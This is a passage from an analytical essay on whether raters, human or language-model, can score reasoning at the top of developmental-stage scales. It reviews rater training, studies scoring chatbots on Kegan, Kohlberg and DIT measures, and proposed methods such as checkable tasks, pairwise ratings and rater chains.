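Training also affected the scores of ordinary passages. On average, the MHC raters scored 57 per cent of the passages higher than the other two raters did, and 19 per cent lower. Dawson compared the raters by scoring system rather than by their own stage, so the study provides no evidence about whether raters at higher stages score complex passages better.

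### Rules about the rater's own stage

Loevinger's scoring system relies on training. Her 1970 manual included exercises for new raters to train themselves, as she recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1985). Zavarella (2009), in *On Construction of a Manual for Item 27 on the SCTi-MAP*, lists the manual's five scoring rules, none of which mentions the rater's own stage. A later edition tells raters to take each response at face value and warns that thinking about it for a long time does not improve the rating.

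Zavarella also reports figures from a 1976 review by Stuart Hauser. Reliability was 0.86 among raters whom Loevinger had trained in person, between 0.89 and 0.92 among self-trained raters, and 0.76 when researchers paired one of each. Hauser concluded that both groups used comparable procedures, but the 0.76 figure suggests that each group had some habits of its own, which agreement within the group would not reveal.

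Cook-Greuter's standard of 85 per cent exact agreement is common in Loevinger's tradition, which also includes the management scholar Bill Torbert's system. Murray (2023), in *A Response to "An Examination of the STAGES Scoring System"*, reports that the most recent group of STAGES scorers did better than this, with 98 per cent accuracy for whole tests and 93 per cent for single completions.

Even these figures could hide complete failure at the top levels. So few tests in the STAGES database scored 6.0 or 6.5 that a scorer who got all of them wrong and everything else right would still be 98 per cent accurate. A scorer could also get every completion at these levels wrong and easily reach 93 per cent. Unless the tests used to assess scorers include many more responses from the top levels, overall accuracy barely measures how well people score those responses.

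Kegan's interview is the one measure for which someone has made an explicit claim about the rater's own development. Berger says training takes a three-day workshop and then, for some people, six months or more, and she emphasises skill and reliability but sets no minimum stage. Van Diemen van Thor (2014), in *Using the 'Autodidact' Subject-Object Interview in coaching*, argues that interviewers have to be developed enough themselves to recognise the stages and the gradations between them. She is a coach who taught herself the method from its published guide and tried it on eight volunteers. She cites the coaching researcher Tatiana Bachkirova, who similarly thinks coaches find it harder to recognise a stage that is unfamiliar to them.

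Van Diemen van Thor also describes how an interviewer might place someone a stage too low. People keep their earlier habits of thought, so an interviewer who does not know how to probe further may collect only self-authored remarks from someone with a self-transforming mind. Even a highly developed scorer could not recover answers to questions the interviewer never asked, and the mistake would be hard to detect because the transcript would contain good evidence for the lower stage.

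This account is plausible, but van Diemen van Thor did not test it. She scored the interviews without the second scorer that the procedure calls for, and did not compare interviewers at different stages. No published study seems to have made that comparison. Researchers could assess the stages of a group of raters, give them all the same responses, and see whether they make more errors on responses above their own stage. They would need to match the raters on training and experience, since people at later stages may also have studied the theory for longer. At the top of the scale they would have a further problem, because they could check the raters' scores only against those of other raters.

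### What a manual can replace

A manual might let raters score responses they do not fully understand, because they can match an answer to an example in the manual. Birdwatchers use field guides in a similar way, identifying a species by its markings without knowing why biologists count it as a separate species. But whoever writes the manual must first understand a stage well enough to describe it, so a manual alone does not let raters score stages beyond that person's understanding.

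A scoring manual may contain little guidance for raters near the top of a scale, as Zavarella's master's thesis shows. She wrote the part of a manual that covers one unfinished sentence, "People who step out of line at work—". Out of 627 responses, only one had scored at the Unitive stage, the last in Cook-Greuter's scale. Its writer thought that the line might or might not matter to anyone, since "everything is in a context, everything is a concept". A rater who learned the stage from this answer could not know whether to look for similar ideas, structure or tone in other responses. Zavarella also found that responses from the later stages were often too unusual to fit any category, so she listed many of them separately.

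Loevinger's rules cover answers that match nothing in the manual, but they rely on the rater's judgment. If no category fits, the rater has to apply the general theory as they understand it. If an answer combines several ideas in a more complex way, the rater scores it one step above the most complex of them, but first has to recognize that the combination is more complex. By default, the rater puts an answer too fragmentary to make sense in the Conformist category, near the bottom of the scale, and would put a very complex answer there too if they mistook it for a fragment.

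Rules about structure, such as those of STAGES, should work on a wider range of responses than examples do, because a scorer can apply them to ideas that nobody has expressed before. STAGES still has a highest category, though. The MHC's rule has no upper limit, but a person or language model applying it can hardly judge whether a response organises ideas in a new and non-arbitrary way without understanding those ideas.

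### Recognition by later generations

People may eventually recognise reasoning that their predecessors could not follow. In 1831 the mathematician Siméon Poisson reviewed a paper by Évariste Galois on when equations can be solved by a formula, and reported that he could not follow the argument well enough to judge whether it was correct. Joseph Liouville published the paper in 1846, and mathematicians came to see it as one of the foundations of modern algebra.

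A higher stage is unlikely to be the only reason Liouville could understand Galois when Poisson could not. Liouville spent more time on the manuscripts, and later mathematicians had the support of better notation and, eventually, textbooks. The case suggests that experts may fail to follow an argument for reasons that have little to do with their stage.

It is less clear whether time would help with reasoning above the highest human stage. Later generations would need to reach a higher stage themselves or find enough support to understand the reasoning. The paraphrasing studies suggest that support might be enough for reasoning one stage up, but they give no reason to expect it to work for reasoning three stages up. Famous cases such as Galois's are also a biased sample, because a brilliant manuscript that nobody ever understood would not be famous.

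### Complexity and obscurity

A rater who cannot follow a response may conclude that it is beyond them without knowing how far beyond. In the sorting study, for example, the Russian pupils on average placed the high-stage statements above the lowest ones but hardly distinguished among the high-stage statements. They might have done this without noticing that the high-stage statements were more sophisticated, because once they had put the statements they recognised as weak at the bottom, only the top places were left.

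All of the statements in that study made sense, so we cannot tell from it where participants would have placed a meaningless one. To address this problem in the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire about moral dilemmas, Rest included items that sound impressive but mean nothing. Researchers discard the results of people who choose too many of them. This check works because the researchers wrote the items and know that they are meaningless, whereas a rater facing an unfamiliar response does not know in advance whether it means anything.

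When a rater cannot follow a response, the chance that it is above the rater's stage depends partly on how common such complex responses are. Suppose one response in a thousand is above the rater's stage, and the rater cannot follow 90 per cent of these. Suppose the rater also cannot follow 2 per cent of the other responses, because they are muddled or badly written. Out of 100,000 responses, the rater will fail to follow 90 that are above their stage and 1,998 that are not, so a response they cannot follow has only about a 4 per cent chance of being above their stage. If one response in ten were above it, the chance would be about 83 per cent.

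Raters therefore have good reason to take more trouble over an obscure page by a distinguished physicist than over one by a stranger. But if the author's reputation also determines the score, the score adds no evidence about the page itself. Commons and Bresette had the same problem when they scored Darwin and Copernicus, because they knew how the two scientists' work had turned out.

Experts disagree about the style of complex reasoning, which makes style an uncertain guide for raters. Murray reports that Cook-Greuter expects responses beyond the Construct-Aware stage to become shorter and simpler, and perhaps more poetic or mystical. O'Fallon expects people to alternate between periods of taking in a new perspective and more active periods, when their responses need not be simpler or more concise. Murray cites two longitudinal studies in support of O'Fallon's view. In an email exchange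 he published with Murray, Thomas Jordan called the conception of late stages the most immediate problem with single-track models of adult development.

Complex thinking may look simple. Murray's *Sentence completion assessments for ego development, meaning-making, and wisdom maturity, including STAGES* (2017) describes a higher-level structure as more complex than what came before, because it combines more abilities, but also simpler, because it organises them better. A rater may therefore be unable to tell from a plain sentence alone, such as Lectica's sentence about mutual trust, how much thinking went into it.

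A joke's score can depend heavily on what the rater sees in it. One person completed Zavarella's sentence by suggesting that people who step out of line might "prefer dancing to staying in line" or need the bathroom. Zavarella took this as a play on the idea that the line is a human invention, and the answer scored at the Construct-Aware stage. Another person wrote that such people should get a big wet kiss on the forehead. Zavarella could not see what this illustrated, so the answer went into the Conformist category by default, five steps lower on a nine-step scale. She acknowledges that she had to guess what people intended when scoring humour.

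People can also become less articulate as they reach the limit of what they understand. One of Berger's interviewees said that none of his words were really capturing what he meant, and described "a sense of not having words". Berger interprets this as someone reaching the edge of his own way of making sense of things. Follow-up questions might show whether a new idea was forming, but in a transcript without them, he would look much like someone who was simply confused.

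Raters seem able to resist some attempts to sound sophisticated. Zavarella describes a 1976 study by Redmore in which people tried to change their scores on Loevinger's test. They found it fairly easy to score lower but extremely difficult to score higher, and those who tried to raise their scores tended to do worse than when they answered normally. This is good evidence that ordinary people cannot reach the later stages just by trying to sound wise, but weaker evidence about anyone who has read thousands of high-scoring answers and can write new ones in the same style.

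## Language models near the top of the scales

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to produce text by predicting how existing text continues. The training text very probably includes Kohlberg's dilemmas, books on adult development and many published sample answers, so models are better prepared than any human test-taker to write in the style of a high stage. A top score shows that a rater found the features of that stage in a model's answer, and text with those features is stage-like whatever produced it. In the MHC, by contrast, a performer's stage depends on which tasks the performer has completed.

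### The Developmental Sentence Completion Test

In May 2026, researchers working with Kegan's theory published the Developmental Sentence Completion Test (DSCT), which has 20 unfinished sentences. Half are about the respondent, such as "When a promise is broken...", and half are about someone else. A rater reads all the answers and assigns one stage. Stage 3 is the socialized mind, Stage 4 is the self-authored mind, and the last, Stage 5, is the self-transforming mind. Raters can also use transitional labels such as 4/5.

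The researchers first tested whether models could recognise stages in simulated people. They took 23 profiles of people at known stages from the literature on Kegan's theory and had a language model answer the questionnaire as each person. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then identified the intended stage of all 23 personas in each of six rounds. Smaller, cheaper models were right 98.3 per cent of the time about personas at a full stage, but only 66.5 per cent of the time about those between two stages.

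This was easier than rating real people. The model playing each persona was told to adopt that persona's developmental outlook, and its answers were unusually uniform. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers one at a time, it placed nearly all of a Stage 4 persona's answers at Stage 4, whereas real people's answers varied much more. Only two of the 23 profiles were at Stage 5, so the experiment provides little evidence about the top of the scale.

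In the second experiment, 83 people from the researchers' personal and professional networks took the test, and three trained raters scored everyone independently. The raters' agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers used the stage that at least two raters had chosen, or the middle one if all three differed. Nobody reached Stage 5 by this rule. A model rater gave the same stage as the human raters to 38 of the 82 people in the comparison, and came within half a stage for 68.

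The study therefore has no Stage 5 answers from real people. To test whether a model could recognise that stage, the researchers had only text that a model had written from a description of it.

In the third experiment, 29 models answered the questionnaire without a persona, following the same instructions as the human participants. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each model's answers three times, and no human rated them.

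| Stage assigned | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 4/5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model rated at Stage 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its own answers at Stage 4, so it did not simply favour itself. Frontier models (the most capable from each developer) averaged 3.97, and smaller models averaged 3.55. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones. The researchers present the ratings as descriptions of text and do not claim that models have developmental stages.

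GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest kind of model in the study, received the lowest rating, Stage 2. It answered many items with one word, such as "Disappointed" or "Relieved", and Gemini's explanation for the rating included this as a reason. But the instructions allowed one-word answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo might well have scored higher if the researchers had asked for a paragraph on each item.

### Models on Kohlberg's stages

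Scores on Kohlberg's scale are even closer to the top. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the one about Heinz. They asked for each answer in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to respond as a moral philosopher. Language models graded more than 600 responses, placing 55 per cent at Stage 5 and 31 per cent at Stage 6. The models' average scores ranged from 5.00 to the maximum of 6.00, which Qwen3-235B Thinking reached.

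The Stage 6 scores are hard to interpret. Kohlberg's manual has no criteria for that stage, so the judges had to rely on a general idea of what universal principles sound like. Kasat and colleagues compare the models with a typical human distribution that has about 5 per cent of people at Stage 6, but nobody using Kohlberg's final manual could have put them there. One source for their human baseline, the Moral Machine experiment, recorded people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare but did not assign stages to their reasoning.

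Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally precedes it. They call this "moral ventriloquism". Developers train chatbots partly on judgments of which answers are better, and answers about rights, dignity and avoiding harm tend to get high ratings. The training target therefore resembles the definition of Kohlberg's highest stages. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their interpretation circular, since models could score high simply because developers favour language that the scale also rates highly.

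This explanation is plausible, but much of Kasat and colleagues' evidence for it is weak. Some models gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that they associate with Stage 3 or 4, but Kohlberg's method assigns stages only to the reasons for a choice. The models also scored about the same on every dilemma, with averages from 5.28 to 5.61, which Kasat and colleagues take as a sign that models are not reasoning about the particular problem. However, Kohlberg expected people to reason at a similar stage across dilemmas, and scores near the maximum have little room to differ.

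They also point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, which used a sparser moral vocabulary than general-purpose models. It averaged 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size, averaged 5.00. At most, this comparison suggests that a model can use a sparser moral vocabulary without scoring lower.

Models tended to score higher if their answers packed more meaning into each sentence (a correlation of 0.61) or had more complex syntax (0.55). The judges may have been responding to dense prose, or they may have been right, since an argument that coordinates several principles often needs longer and denser sentences. Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting the same argument in plain and elaborate styles and comparing the scores.

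### Choosing between printed statements

The Defining Issues Test can be scored without a judge. Test-takers read a dilemma, rate 12 statements about it and rank the four most important. Their P score depends on how highly they rank postconventional statements, which are those from Stages 5 and 6. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) explains that a postconventional statement earns four points if ranked first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth, and that the total is multiplied by ten. Someone who ranks such statements first and third scores 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. Some dilemmas have only three postconventional statements, so the highest possible average in that study was 96.67. Random answers would average about 31. Human averages are 40 to 46 for college students and adults in general, and 53 to 63 for graduate students.

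Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave the second version of the test to four chatbots, ten times each. ChatGPT 5 averaged 63.8, Claude 4 63.0, ChatGPT 4o 59.4 and Claude 4.1 57.6. These scores are close to those of graduate students and well below the maximum, though the comparison with students is rough because the two versions use different dilemmas. The test also sorts people into seven types, and all 40 runs came out as Type 7, the last, so the same answers reached the ceiling of the type classification but not of the score.

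A higher P score, however, would mean only that a chatbot chose postconventional statements more consistently, which is not evidence of a stage above 6. Because the test supplies the arguments, a chatbot could also prefer ones it could not explain, as people sometimes do. Another comparison, *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas*, has the same limit. It gave the test to seven chatbots and found the strongest postconventional preference in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

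### Models as raters

Language models produced both the DSCT ratings and the Kohlberg scores, and researchers know little about how accurately models rate responses near the top of a scale. The best direct evidence comes from *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences*, in which GPT-4o applied the STAGES questions to 58 completed sentences that experts had scored with Cook-Greuter's system. Overall agreement was substantial, with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, of 0.78. But the experts had placed only five sentences at level 5.5 or above, and GPT-4o matched their scores exactly on two of the five.

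GPT-4o gave the top score, 6.5, to only one sentence, which the experts had placed at 4. Its writer hoped that humanity would solve its problems by embracing "a humanistic posture and integral way of thinking". Another writer mentioned being honest with themselves, then called this "a claim that may itself be a delusion". The experts put this answer at 5, and GPT-4o put it at 3. The first answer uses the vocabulary of people who write about late stages, while the second is plainer but shows its writer questioning their own statement.

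The scores also depended heavily on which model did the rating. On 32 practice sentences with an average expert score of 3.97, GPT-4 averaged 3.55 and GPT-4 Turbo 4.91. Switching only the model could therefore move a group's average score by more than a full level.

A model can still score inaccurately when given the scoring manual. Madl and Cook-Greuter gave the full manual to GPT-4o and to o3, a later OpenAI model built for reasoning. The models' scores agreed with the expert's in only 40.1 and 44.9 per cent of cases, respectively, and some were three or four stages off. Newer models may do better, but a similar test would be needed to show it.

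Madl and Cook-Greuter then built a more accurate system. They used a language model to write and improve 75 short rubrics, each covering one feature of an answer, and trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the stage from the rubric scores. The system agreed with Cook-Greuter's own scoring on 86.1 per cent of 851 sets of answers, about the standard required of human raters, and with an independent rater's scoring on 85.1 per cent of another 47 sets.

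Accuracy was lower at the top. The highest stage in the 851 sets was Construct-Aware, with 30 people. The classifier placed 20 of them correctly and must have placed the other ten too low, because none of the 851 people was at Unitive, the stage above. A classifier trained only on these people has a category ceiling one stage below the top of the scoring manual.

Some of the rubrics score what people value as well as how they organise their ideas. One gives its highest marks to an answer motivated by compassion or universal principles. This may work well for human respondents, if people who write such answers tend to be at later stages. Madl and Cook-Greuter calibrated their system on people, though, and a chatbot could score high on the same rubric because it was trained to sound compassionate.

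Model raters can score people lower or higher than human raters do. In the second DSCT experiment, the model rater gave people an average of 3.44, slightly below the human raters' 3.62. The researchers also asked participants to have their usual chatbot assess them from past conversations. For the 69 people with all the necessary ratings, these assessments averaged 4.15, compared with 3.67 from the human raters, and 41 per cent were at least a full stage away from the human rating. The bias seems to depend on the kind of text as well as on the model. Nobody has measured it for the text in the third experiment, which models wrote in their own default style.

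Agreement between model raters does not rule out a shared bias. In the study by Kasat and colleagues, three model judges from different companies gave average scores between 5.35 and 5.47. But the judges had probably learned from much of the same text, so they could make the same mistakes, as human raters who trained together could. A better check would be to mix the 29 models' DSCT answers with answers from people, remove anything that identifies the writers, and give them to trained human raters. Even this would work only up to the stages that human raters can recognise.

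### Answering at a chosen stage

If test-takers can raise their scores when asked to, a high score is weaker evidence about how they reason. People seem to find it hard to raise their scores when they have to write the answers themselves, as in Redmore's study of Loevinger's test.

Scoring above one's usual level is easier when people can choose between printed answers and know whom to imitate. In 1983, Nicholas Emler and two colleagues had students take the Defining Issues Test both as themselves and as they thought someone with different politics would. Conservative and moderate students raised their P scores when they answered as a left-wing radical. Apparently they already understood the higher-scoring statements but preferred others. This supports Emler's view that the test partly measures politics, but it also shows that people can score above their usual level without having developed.

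Language models can also change their scores in writing. The simulated personas in the DSCT study answered at whatever stage their profile described. In *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*, Kim, Hong and Kim (2026) wrote prompts for different Kohlberg stages and used the Defining Issues Test to check that models answered accordingly. The prompts affected more than moral vocabulary, because they also changed how models answered MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem solving. Prompts for more advanced stages often went with better results. A model that scores at different stages under different prompts has no single stage for a test to discover.

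Developers can also train models to reach the top category. Endo (2026) proposes training models on written dilemmas and principled solutions so that their reasoning reaches Kohlberg's Stage 6. If such a model then scored at Stage 6, the training would have succeeded in making its answers resemble the examples, but researchers would still have to find out whether it could settle a conflict between principles that the examples did not cover.

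These findings make it likely that models score high at least partly because they have learned the published language of high stages, but they do not show that models can only reproduce that language. A writer who is convincing at several stages may have learned several styles, or may understand all of those stages and choose between them. Most adults could imitate a ten-year-old's moral reasoning and still have a stage of their own. Imitating a stage above one's own should be harder, and the DSCT personas are weak evidence for that because only five of the 23 were above Stage 4.

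Kohlberg's and Kegan's interviewers kept asking why to find out whether people understood the reasoning behind their answers. The DSCT researchers collected each model's 20 answers in one pass and asked no follow-up questions. A model that had only the right phrases might contradict itself or begin to repeat them if questioned further. Good answers to every follow-up question would be better evidence than its original answers, although a model may also have learned from published interviews how people respond to being pressed.

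### Scoring completed tasks

The MHC's formula for stage does not include experience, age or understanding, so a program can perform at the metasystematic stage just as a person can, even if the program does so by imitation.

Suppose a model received a new version of the four-story problem, with different objects and a different pair of stories sharing the same structure. It might write an elegant paragraph about how every system of values makes sense in its own context. A rater using Kegan's stages might classify that paragraph as self-transforming, even though it would not identify the matching pair. A bare list of which objects in one story correspond to which in the other would identify the pair. The 1982 version would be a poor test because models could have learned the solution from the paper.

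This reply is strong against the idea that only humans can have a stage of performance, but it is weaker at showing what a correct answer means. There are only six ways to match three objects in one story with three in another, and four stories make six pairs, so once somebody has laid out the rankings, a short program could find the identical structures by checking 36 matchings. If this counts as completing the task, a metasystematic performance may require very little general ability. If it does not count, the scorer has to know how the performer reached the answer, which is often difficult with a language model. Commons could also say that the programmer supplied the hardest part by deciding to compare the stories as structures. The program would then have had support, while a model that thought of writing the program itself would not.

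The closest study to this approach is *Species of Mind* (2025), which gave four chatbots an 85-question test of cognitive development covering mathematical, causal, spatial, verbal and other reasoning. The test's designers had set each question's level in advance. At the highest of the five levels, epistemological awareness, people have to judge standards of evidence, for example by recognising that one negative result can refute a hypothesis that many positive results support.

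| Performer | Average score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.0 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 87.9% |
| Grok 4.0 | 78.0% |
| University students | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek | 66.1% |
| 18-year-olds | 56.5% |
| 15-year-olds | 45.9% |

The chatbots' scores fell as the questions became more complex, as people's did. Three of the four failed number series in which two separate sequences alternated. When told their answers were wrong, they identified their mistake, which was to look for a single rule, and solved the problems. All four also did worse on visual and spatial problems than on mathematical and causal ones. Some failed puzzles that eight-year-olds usually solve, but succeeded when given the same puzzles in another format. A failure can therefore reflect a task's format as well as its complexity. *Profiles of Mind* (2026), a later account of the comparison, likewise reports that ChatGPT and Gemini outperformed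 university students in mathematics and causal reasoning, while all four models did poorly on visual and spatial tasks.

On the moral questions, the chatbots tended to choose the answer that served the interests of the group over the most principled one, which is surprising for models that write postconventional essays about Heinz. In one question, residents oppose a pharmaceutical factory that the state wants to build near them. The chatbots preferred to build it where nobody objected, but the highest-scoring answer was to build it as planned, because the state is responsible to the whole country. A thoughtful person could defend either answer, so the low score may reflect the designers' idea of a principle more than the chatbots' reasoning.

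Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also used questions with set answers in *CogLM*, which has 1,220 questions covering ten abilities from Piaget's theory. They found that advanced models such as GPT-4 had abilities comparable to those of a 20-year-old. But Piaget's sequence ends with formal operations, so even a perfect score would not show postformal reasoning.

None of these studies of language models used a task above the metasystematic order. Responding to dilemmas, completing sentences and ranking printed statements don't require any particular order of reasoning. The epistemological questions in *Species of Mind* may call for systematic or metasystematic reasoning, but answering them doesn't require fitting several metasystems into a new paradigm. The theorems that AI systems have recently proved might be more complex tasks, but they have no assigned MHC orders.

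### Rising scores across model generations

The upward trend in the DSCT ratings was strong. Release date and whether a model was a frontier or a smaller one together accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation between models. Extending the trend cannot predict when models will pass the human range, because Stage 5 is the scale's last category. A model whose reasoning went beyond anything a person could do would at best receive the same score as an unusually reflective adult.

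Suppose one company's models start at Stage 4 and gain half a stage every year, while a rival's do the same but stop improving at Stage 5. On a scale that ends at Stage 5, both would score 4, 4.5 and 5, and then 5 every year after that. Qwen3-235B Thinking has already reached the top of Kohlberg's scale with an average of 6.00, so no successor can score higher, however much more complex its reasoning is.

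Below the ceiling, scores can rise without the reasoning becoming more complex. Newer models may write longer answers, and later training data contain more writing about developmental stages, including studies of how language models score. Developers also change what they reward in training. Han and Chua found that Claude 4.1 scored significantly lower than its predecessor on postconventional reasoning. A change in score in either direction does not by itself show that the newer model reasoned better or worse.

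The scores also cannot show that models are still within the human range. The DSCT instructions tell respondents to write down the first thought that comes to mind, so a respondent capable of much more complex reasoning could follow them and score at Stage 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, correctly identified every Stage 5 persona in the first experiment, but its own answers scored a full stage lower. It may have been unable to write Stage 5 answers, or it may have written lower-stage ones because nobody had asked for Stage 5.

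## Scoring higher-order performances without a rater at that stage

To measure very complex reasoning without a rater who already reasons that way, researchers could try setting tasks that a program can mark, comparing performers with one another, building a chain of raters that rises one stage at a time, or waiting to see how other people receive a piece of work. All of these can help to tell better work from worse. To assign a stage, a method also has to show how many layers of simpler actions the work organises.

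### Tasks a program can check

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A researcher could therefore set a problem that nobody has solved, as long as a program can check the answers.

In the four-story problem, participants build a framework for comparing rankings. A task one order higher should make them relate two such frameworks. Commons and Richards say that the theorist Powell modelled postformal thinking on category operations, which mathematicians developed partly to relate the branches of mathematics to one another. A small puzzle can use the same idea.

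Participants read two sets of stories. Each story in the first set ranks a few people, with ties allowed. Each story in the second describes nested clubs, the largest of which includes everyone. Two rankings, or two arrangements of clubs, are alike if swapping names turns one into the other. Participants have to find a rule that turns every ranking into an arrangement of clubs and back, so that two rankings are alike exactly when their arrangements are.

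One such rule forms a club for each rank, made up of everyone at that rank or above. If Ana outranks Ben and Ben outranks Cy, the clubs are Ana alone, Ana with Ben, and all three. If Ana and Ben tie above Cy, there are only two clubs, Ana with Ben and all three. Three people allow 13 rankings and 13 arrangements of clubs, so a program can quickly check any proposed rule.

A participant could also pass without any general idea, by matching each ranking to an arrangement in a 13-line table. The designer could prevent this by asking for a rule that works for any number of people, because ten people already have 102,247,563 possible rankings, too many to list by hand. A program could then check a formal proof of the rule.

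The design is doubtful because its solution may not be paradigmatic, even though it relates two frameworks. The rule about clubs fits in one sentence, and someone could find it by comparing a single ranking with a single arrangement of clubs, which is metasystematic at most. The added layer may only add more nesting. The definition of the paradigmatic order also requires a new paradigm, and a rule about nested clubs isn't enough to found one.

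Harder puzzles do not help. If designers set a puzzle they cannot solve, a program can still mark the answers, so the puzzle can test difficulty. But the designers can only guess the order of a solution, because they do not know what it involves.

In their scoring manual, Commons and colleagues hold that an event is real in a scientific sense only if there are two independent ways to detect it. A correct answer to one puzzle is one way to detect paradigmatic reasoning. A second could be tasks with quite different content that other designers had also analysed as paradigmatic. If each person who passed every metasystematic task then passed either nearly all or nearly none of the new tasks, that would suggest a real step. Researchers would still depend on the designers' analysis to call it a step in hierarchical complexity.

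### Comparing performers in pairs

A comparison between two performers needs no top category. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A − θ_B) / (1 + exp(θ_A − θ_B))

This is the Rasch formula with a second performer in place of the task. Chess federations use the same idea in Elo ratings, R, on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

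Suppose judges prefer one model's solutions to a human expert's three times out of four, and a newer model's to the older model's just as often. Each model is then 1.1 logits, or 191 Elo points, above the performer it beat. The newer model is 382 points above the expert and should win 90 per cent of their comparisons. A third model that beat the newer one three times out of four would be another 191 points higher, and the scale could continue indefinitely.

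The ratings have no ceiling, but they measure whatever wins comparisons. Suppose two performers can both reason systematically, but the first solves 90 per cent of systematic problems and the second solves 99 per cent. If a point goes to whoever solves a problem that the other fails, the second wins 11 points for every one the first wins. That puts them 417 Elo points apart, a wider gap than the one between the newer model and the human expert, although neither has performed above the systematic order.

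When problems have no right answer, someone has to judge which response is more complex. This is easier than assigning a stage, but the judge still has to see the difference. In the sorting study by Boom and colleagues, the Dutch students as a group did not separate stages 4 and 5. Suppose careful judges would prefer the newer model to the expert 90 per cent of the time, but the actual judges guess on half of the pairs. The newer model then wins only 70 per cent of comparisons, and its lead shrinks from 2.2 logits to 0.85. Hiring more judges of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2.2. The MHC manual similarly warns that more people having the same experience do not count as more independent paths of detection.

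The formulas also assume that performers can be placed on a single scale. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the model's best fit gives all three the same rating. The diner in Madras had circular preferences like these, and judges who weigh clarity against depth could easily have them too.

Researchers could anchor the ratings by including responses of known order, up to metasystematic. They would then know how many points usually separate one order from the next and could use that spacing to estimate the order of responses rated above the last anchor. But this assumes that higher orders are equally spaced, and a response could score above the last anchor as easily by being more accurate or polished as by reaching a new order.

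### A chain of raters

If people can understand reasoning about one stage above what they produce, as the paraphrasing studies suggest, a rater could recognise people or models one stage above their own. Those people or models could then rate candidates for the next stage. Unlike an Elo rating, this chain would give a count of stages.

Its errors accumulate quickly. Suppose that at each link one candidate in ten reasons at the next stage, and that competent raters accept 90 per cent of these candidates and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, they accept 90 correctly and 45 by mistake, so a third of the next group of raters do not reason at the required stage. Suppose too that these unqualified raters cannot tell which candidates reason at the next stage and accept half of them regardless.

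| Link in the chain | Accepted candidates who really are at the new stage |
|---|---|
| First | 67% |
| Second | 30% |
| Third | 16% |

After three links the chain is little better than choosing candidates at random, which would be right 10 per cent of the time.

Panels would help a great deal if their members made mistakes independently. If three competent raters at the first link judged independently and had to agree, 99.8 per cent of the candidates they accepted would be right. But raters who learned from the same link below are likely to share its mistakes, and models trained on the same text are likely to share mistakes too. A chain that began with GPT-4o's apparent preference for late-stage vocabulary could select for it at every link, and its raters would still agree with one another.

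Psychologists could test the method at stages that experts can already score. They could start with raters at the formal stage, have them choose raters for the systematic stage, have those choose raters for the metasystematic stage, and compare the choices with expert scores. If the chain failed there, nobody should trust it at higher stages. Success would make the next link more credible, though still untested. Even then, each step would be an order of complexity only if the raters looked for new and non-arbitrary coordination, rather than simply choosing whoever seemed cleverer than themselves.

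### Waiting for the effects of a work

The fourth method leaves the judgment to later users of a work, who sometimes respond quickly. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions a further counterexample, directly inspired by the model's, that people constructed almost entirely themselves.

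This is good evidence that the model's idea was useful to experts, but weak evidence about the idea's order, because a clever shortcut can be useful to a whole profession without organising anything at a higher order.

A result's effects also depend on what else is happening at the time. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026) quotes a November post in which Aaronson mentions a theorem about quantum computing that Yupan Liu had proved with help from AI. Aaronson thought that as recently as 2025 it would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory, but by November 2026 there were so many others that he had to remind himself it had happened. As with Mendel's paper, the same reasoning would have been received differently in another year.

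New tools can also change the effects of old work. In 2016, Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot determine the 8,000th number in the Busy Beaver sequence. Others gradually lowered this to the 393rd, and in October 2026 a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements lowered it to the 230th. Some of the response to the 2016 paper therefore depended on better tools, so a scorer could not have inferred the paper's order from the speed of the response.

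### The proofs of autumn 2026

The strongest test for all these methods is a group of theorems that AI systems proved in autumn 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI published on 6 October. The unreleased model that produced them had tried about 4,000 open problems and used roughly three hours of heavy computing for each one it solved.

One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 1, in which the numbers wrap round at some value p, as hours do on a clock. Any two of the equations x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1 and x₁ − x₃ = 0 can hold together, but all three cannot, because the first two make x₁ − x₃ equal to 2. The theorem shows that, if p is large enough, finding values that satisfy even 1 per cent of a large set of such equations is NP-hard, even when some choice of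 values satisfies 99 per cent. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

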